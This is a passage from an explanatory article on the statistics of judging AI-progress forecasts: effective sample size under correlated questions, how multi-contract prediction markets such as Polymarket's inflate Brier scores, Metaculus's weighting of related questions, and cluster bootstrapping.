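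Published rules of thumb for how many questions are needed vary a lot. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* gives a figure of around 100 for separating consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, while FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* gives more than 1,000 for telling a good forecaster from a great one. These figures are compatible because smaller gaps take more questions to detect. If d is 0.15, 100 questions are enough to detect a gap of about 0.04, and 1,000 are enough to detect a gap of about 0.013.

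Two forecasters may differ in skill even when the difference between their scores isn't statistically significant. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions. The bots were behind by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. Metaculus warned readers not to call this a tie, since there was too little data to conclude that the true gap was zero.

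### Why AI questions move together

All of these calculations assume that questions are independent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this reasonable for markets on a wide mix of topics, but it is less reasonable for a set of AI questions, because their topics are closely related.

OpenAI's announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024, for example, settled Metaculus's question about a score of 85% on ARC-AGI and raised the best score on FrontierMath more than tenfold. Forecasters who had not expected a new kind of model were too low on both benchmarks for the same reason, so counting these as two separate failures would exaggerate the evidence against them. Similarly, a year without any new method would have made cautious forecasters look right on several questions for a single reason.

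*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* uses an example to show how a hidden common cause affects scores. Somebody secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, each later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a one-third chance. People who can't see the first coin should forecast a 50% chance of heads for each later flip, which gives an average log score of −0.69 whatever happens. Someone who always forecasts 67% averages −0.64 if the hidden coin landed heads and −0.87 if it landed tails.

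So the overconfident forecaster has an even chance of looking better than the one who gave the right probabilities. When that happens, a longer series only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain, because every flip depends on the same hidden coin. In AI forecasting, the hidden coin could be whether some new training method works this year.

Related outcomes don't always produce related scores, though. If a crowd gives 30% to half of its benchmark questions and 70% to the other half, an unexpectedly good model makes the first half score worse and the second half score better, so the effects on the overall score partly cancel. Scores are most closely related when the crowd leans the same way on every question.

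### How many independent questions is a set worth?

Suppose n questions fall into groups of m, and the scores of any two questions in the same group have a correlation of r. If the groups are independent of each other, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If Metaculus's 64 questions came in eight groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would carry as much information as 64 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 21, independent questions. The standard error would rise from 0.025 to 0.044, and the crowd's lead over a forecast of 50% would be only one standard error.

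| Correlation within groups of eight | Effective sample size | Standard error | Crowd's lead over 50%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.025 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 0.033 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 0.044 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.053 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.071 | 0.6 |

Adding more questions to the same groups hardly helps. If the correlation is 0.3 and each of the eight groups grows from eight questions to sixteen, the effective sample size rises from 21 to 23. Adding eight new groups of eight questions instead would raise it to 41. In the example with the hidden coin, any two flips have a correlation of one-ninth, so 64 flips give as much information as eight independent ones, and adding more flips can never raise that number above nine.

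The 0.3 is an assumption, because a search found no published estimate of the correlation among AI questions. Tests given to language models show how much the correlation among related questions can vary. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence, so the questions provided about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. On another reading test, the correct standard error was only 10% larger than the one that assumed independence.

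### Two findings about bias, with correlation

In Dillon's 2021 study, 11 of 41 AI developments happened on time, compared with about 17.5 expected. The study put the chance of so few at 2.5%, but this assumes the questions were independent.

Correlation between questions makes such a shortfall less surprising. If the questions were independent, the number of developments would have a standard deviation of about 3. If they fall into groups of eight with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the variance is 3.1 times as large, the standard deviation is about 5.4, and the chance of 11 or fewer developments rises to about 13%. With a correlation of 0.1, that chance is about 7%. Both percentages assume a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for only five or so groups. Dillon was aware of the problem and described the published probabilities as closer to lower bounds.

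The evidence that Metaculus's crowd underestimated benchmark scores weakens in the same way. On 32 tournament questions, the results fell on average at position 0.63 in the crowd's forecasts, 2.5 standard errors above the 0.5 expected from a calibrated crowd. But many of the benchmarks appeared in three questions, each for a different date. If every benchmark had three questions with a correlation of 0.3, the gap would be only 2.0 standard errors. If the questions formed groups of eight with the same correlation, because the same models improved several benchmarks, it would be 1.4.

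### Twenty-five contracts and one winner

Related contracts can also make forecasts look much better than they were. Suppose a market on which company has the best AI model, like Polymarket's monthly ones, lists 25 companies. Traders price the favourite at 50%, the next company at 30%, a third at 15%, and the other 22 at about 0.2% each. The company priced at 30% wins.

The favourite's contract has a Brier score of 0.25, the winner's 0.49, and the third company's 0.02. The other 22 score almost zero. The scores add up to 0.76, so the average across all 25 contracts is 0.03, which looks very good even though the market's favourite lost.

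The average would have looked good whoever won:

| Winner | Average over 25 contracts | Score for the whole event |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite, at 50% | 0.015 | 0.36 |
| Second company, at 30% | 0.031 | 0.76 |
| Third company, at 15% | 0.043 | 1.06 |
| One of the other 22 | 0.054 | 1.36 |

The last column adds up the contracts' scores without dividing by 25. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, scores events this way, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. A forecast that gives K companies equal chances scores 1 − 1/K if one of them wins, which is 0.96 for all 25 companies. The traders did better, at 0.76. But someone who knew only that one of the top three would win, and gave each a one-in-three chance, would have scored 0.67. On this occasion, the traders' ranking of those three companies made their forecast worse.

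Mixing events of this kind with ordinary questions can distort an average. Suppose an analyst has ten separate yes-or-no questions with an average Brier score of 0.20 and adds the 25 contracts. The average over all 35 falls to 0.08. If the analyst instead counts the market as one question, they should first halve its score to 0.38, because the 0-to-2 scale gives a yes-or-no question twice its usual Brier score. The average over the eleven questions is then 0.22.

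Calibration has the same weakness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One in five of the front-runners wins, twice the forecast rate, so this forecaster looks badly calibrated despite giving the more useful forecast. All 100 forecasts depend on a single result, which is far too little to test calibration.

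### When events replace contracts on Polymarket

Counting by event instead of by contract can reverse a finding. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of Polymarket contracts priced below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every contract counted equally. When they grouped the contracts by event and gave every event equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1%.

The 95% interval runs from a loss of 8.4% to a loss of 4.2% for the first average and from a gain of 1.3% to a gain of 6.9% for the second, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Nearly all of it comes from the number of contracts in each event. An event with forty contracts counts forty times in the first average and once in the second, and events with many contracts tended to have lower returns on longshots. The study's weighting of contracts within an event changed the result by less than 0.1 percentage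 points.

Both numbers can be right. If longshots gain 20% in ten events with one contract each and lose 20% in one event with 40 contracts, the average contract loses 12% and the average event gains 16%. The contract average is more useful to someone who buys longshots in every contract, while the event average is better for judging whether unlikely outcomes are overpriced in a typical event.

Weighting events by the money spent on longshots gives a third estimate, a loss of 19.3%, with an interval that includes a gain.

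The choice between weighting contracts equally and weighting events equally could matter for AI too. At least half of the events in Polymarket's technology category had only one contract, but the largest had 47. The 20.7% loss on technology longshots weights contracts equally. The loss might shrink or disappear if events were weighted equally, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't report that figure for technology.

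### Scoring events and weighting questions

Scoring each event once prevents a long list of companies with little chance of winning from making the forecasts look more accurate than they are. It also leaves much less data, since a monthly market on the best AI model gives only twelve scores a year. It isn't always clear what one event is. Some of Polymarket's events list rival answers to one question, while others collect related questions that can all resolve yes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat their event average as a secondary result for this reason.

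In *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, Metaculus describes a compromise for its bot tournaments. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions. Eight related questions count as about 2.8. Eight groups of eight would therefore count as 22.5, close to the 21 that the formula gives with a correlation of 0.3.

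The weights can change the rankings a lot. In September 2024, they moved one bot from 13th place to 6th, mainly because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as only one and a half. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus admits that the weights are partly a matter of judgement and don't capture every connection between questions. For example, two AI questions that seem unrelated may depend on the same model.

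### Resampling whole groups

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the existing scores, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the average changes. If the questions are related, the analyst should draw whole groups of them instead of single questions, to preserve the correlation between their scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the standard remedy for clustered data and uses it for several wordings of the same question. It also cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

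The method needs a reasonable number of groups. Metaculus found that its bootstrap became unreliable with fewer than about ten scores. For one bot with five weighted questions, the bootstrap gave an interval from −4 to 10, while a t-test, a standard test that allows for small samples, gave −115 to 130. The bootstrap could also be unreliable with eight groups of AI questions, however many questions each group contained. Resampling also can't reveal a cause that all the groups share. If AI progressed unusually fast throughout the period, every new sample will come from that same fast period.

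### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

If two crowds answer the same questions, a hard question worsens both crowds' scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out when they are compared. If the differences between their scores on each question have a standard deviation (d) of 0.15, detecting an average gap of 0.02 takes about 440 shared questions. If the crowds answered separate sets, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, each crowd would need about 1,570 questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compared language models on shared Polymarket questions, with a bootstrap interval for each difference.

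The comparison can need even fewer questions when forecasters mostly agree. ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes some of its questions from forecasting platforms, tested superforecasters who had seen a market price for each question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that their Brier score on 57 resolved questions was 0.017 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. That interval implies a d of only about 0.065, so detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 83 independent questions. But Dominus tested 527 forecasters against the market, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons.

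Even when two crowds answer the same questions, the differences between their scores can still be correlated across questions. If one crowd is more optimistic about AI, it will give higher probabilities on most of the questions, and a single good year for AI will make it look more skilful on all of them. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question first and then allowing for groups of related differences.

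### Spreading questions over several years

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single hidden event can decide the whole result. The forecasts have to be made at different times, not just resolve at different times. If people made all their forecasts in November 2024, before o3, then questions resolving in 2025 and 2026 would both test whether they had foreseen reasoning models. To avoid this, the second set of forecasts has to be made after o3 is public.

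Collecting questions from many independent groups is the best protection against one unusual year, but it is slow. If AI questions come in groups of eight with a correlation of 0.3, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 1,370 questions from about 170 independent groups. If the questions were all independent, 440 would be enough. Metaculus had resolved 64 yes-or-no AI questions by May 2023. Collecting enough questions would take years, and the forecasters and the technology would both change in that time, so the older scores may be weak evidence of how accurate current forecasters are.
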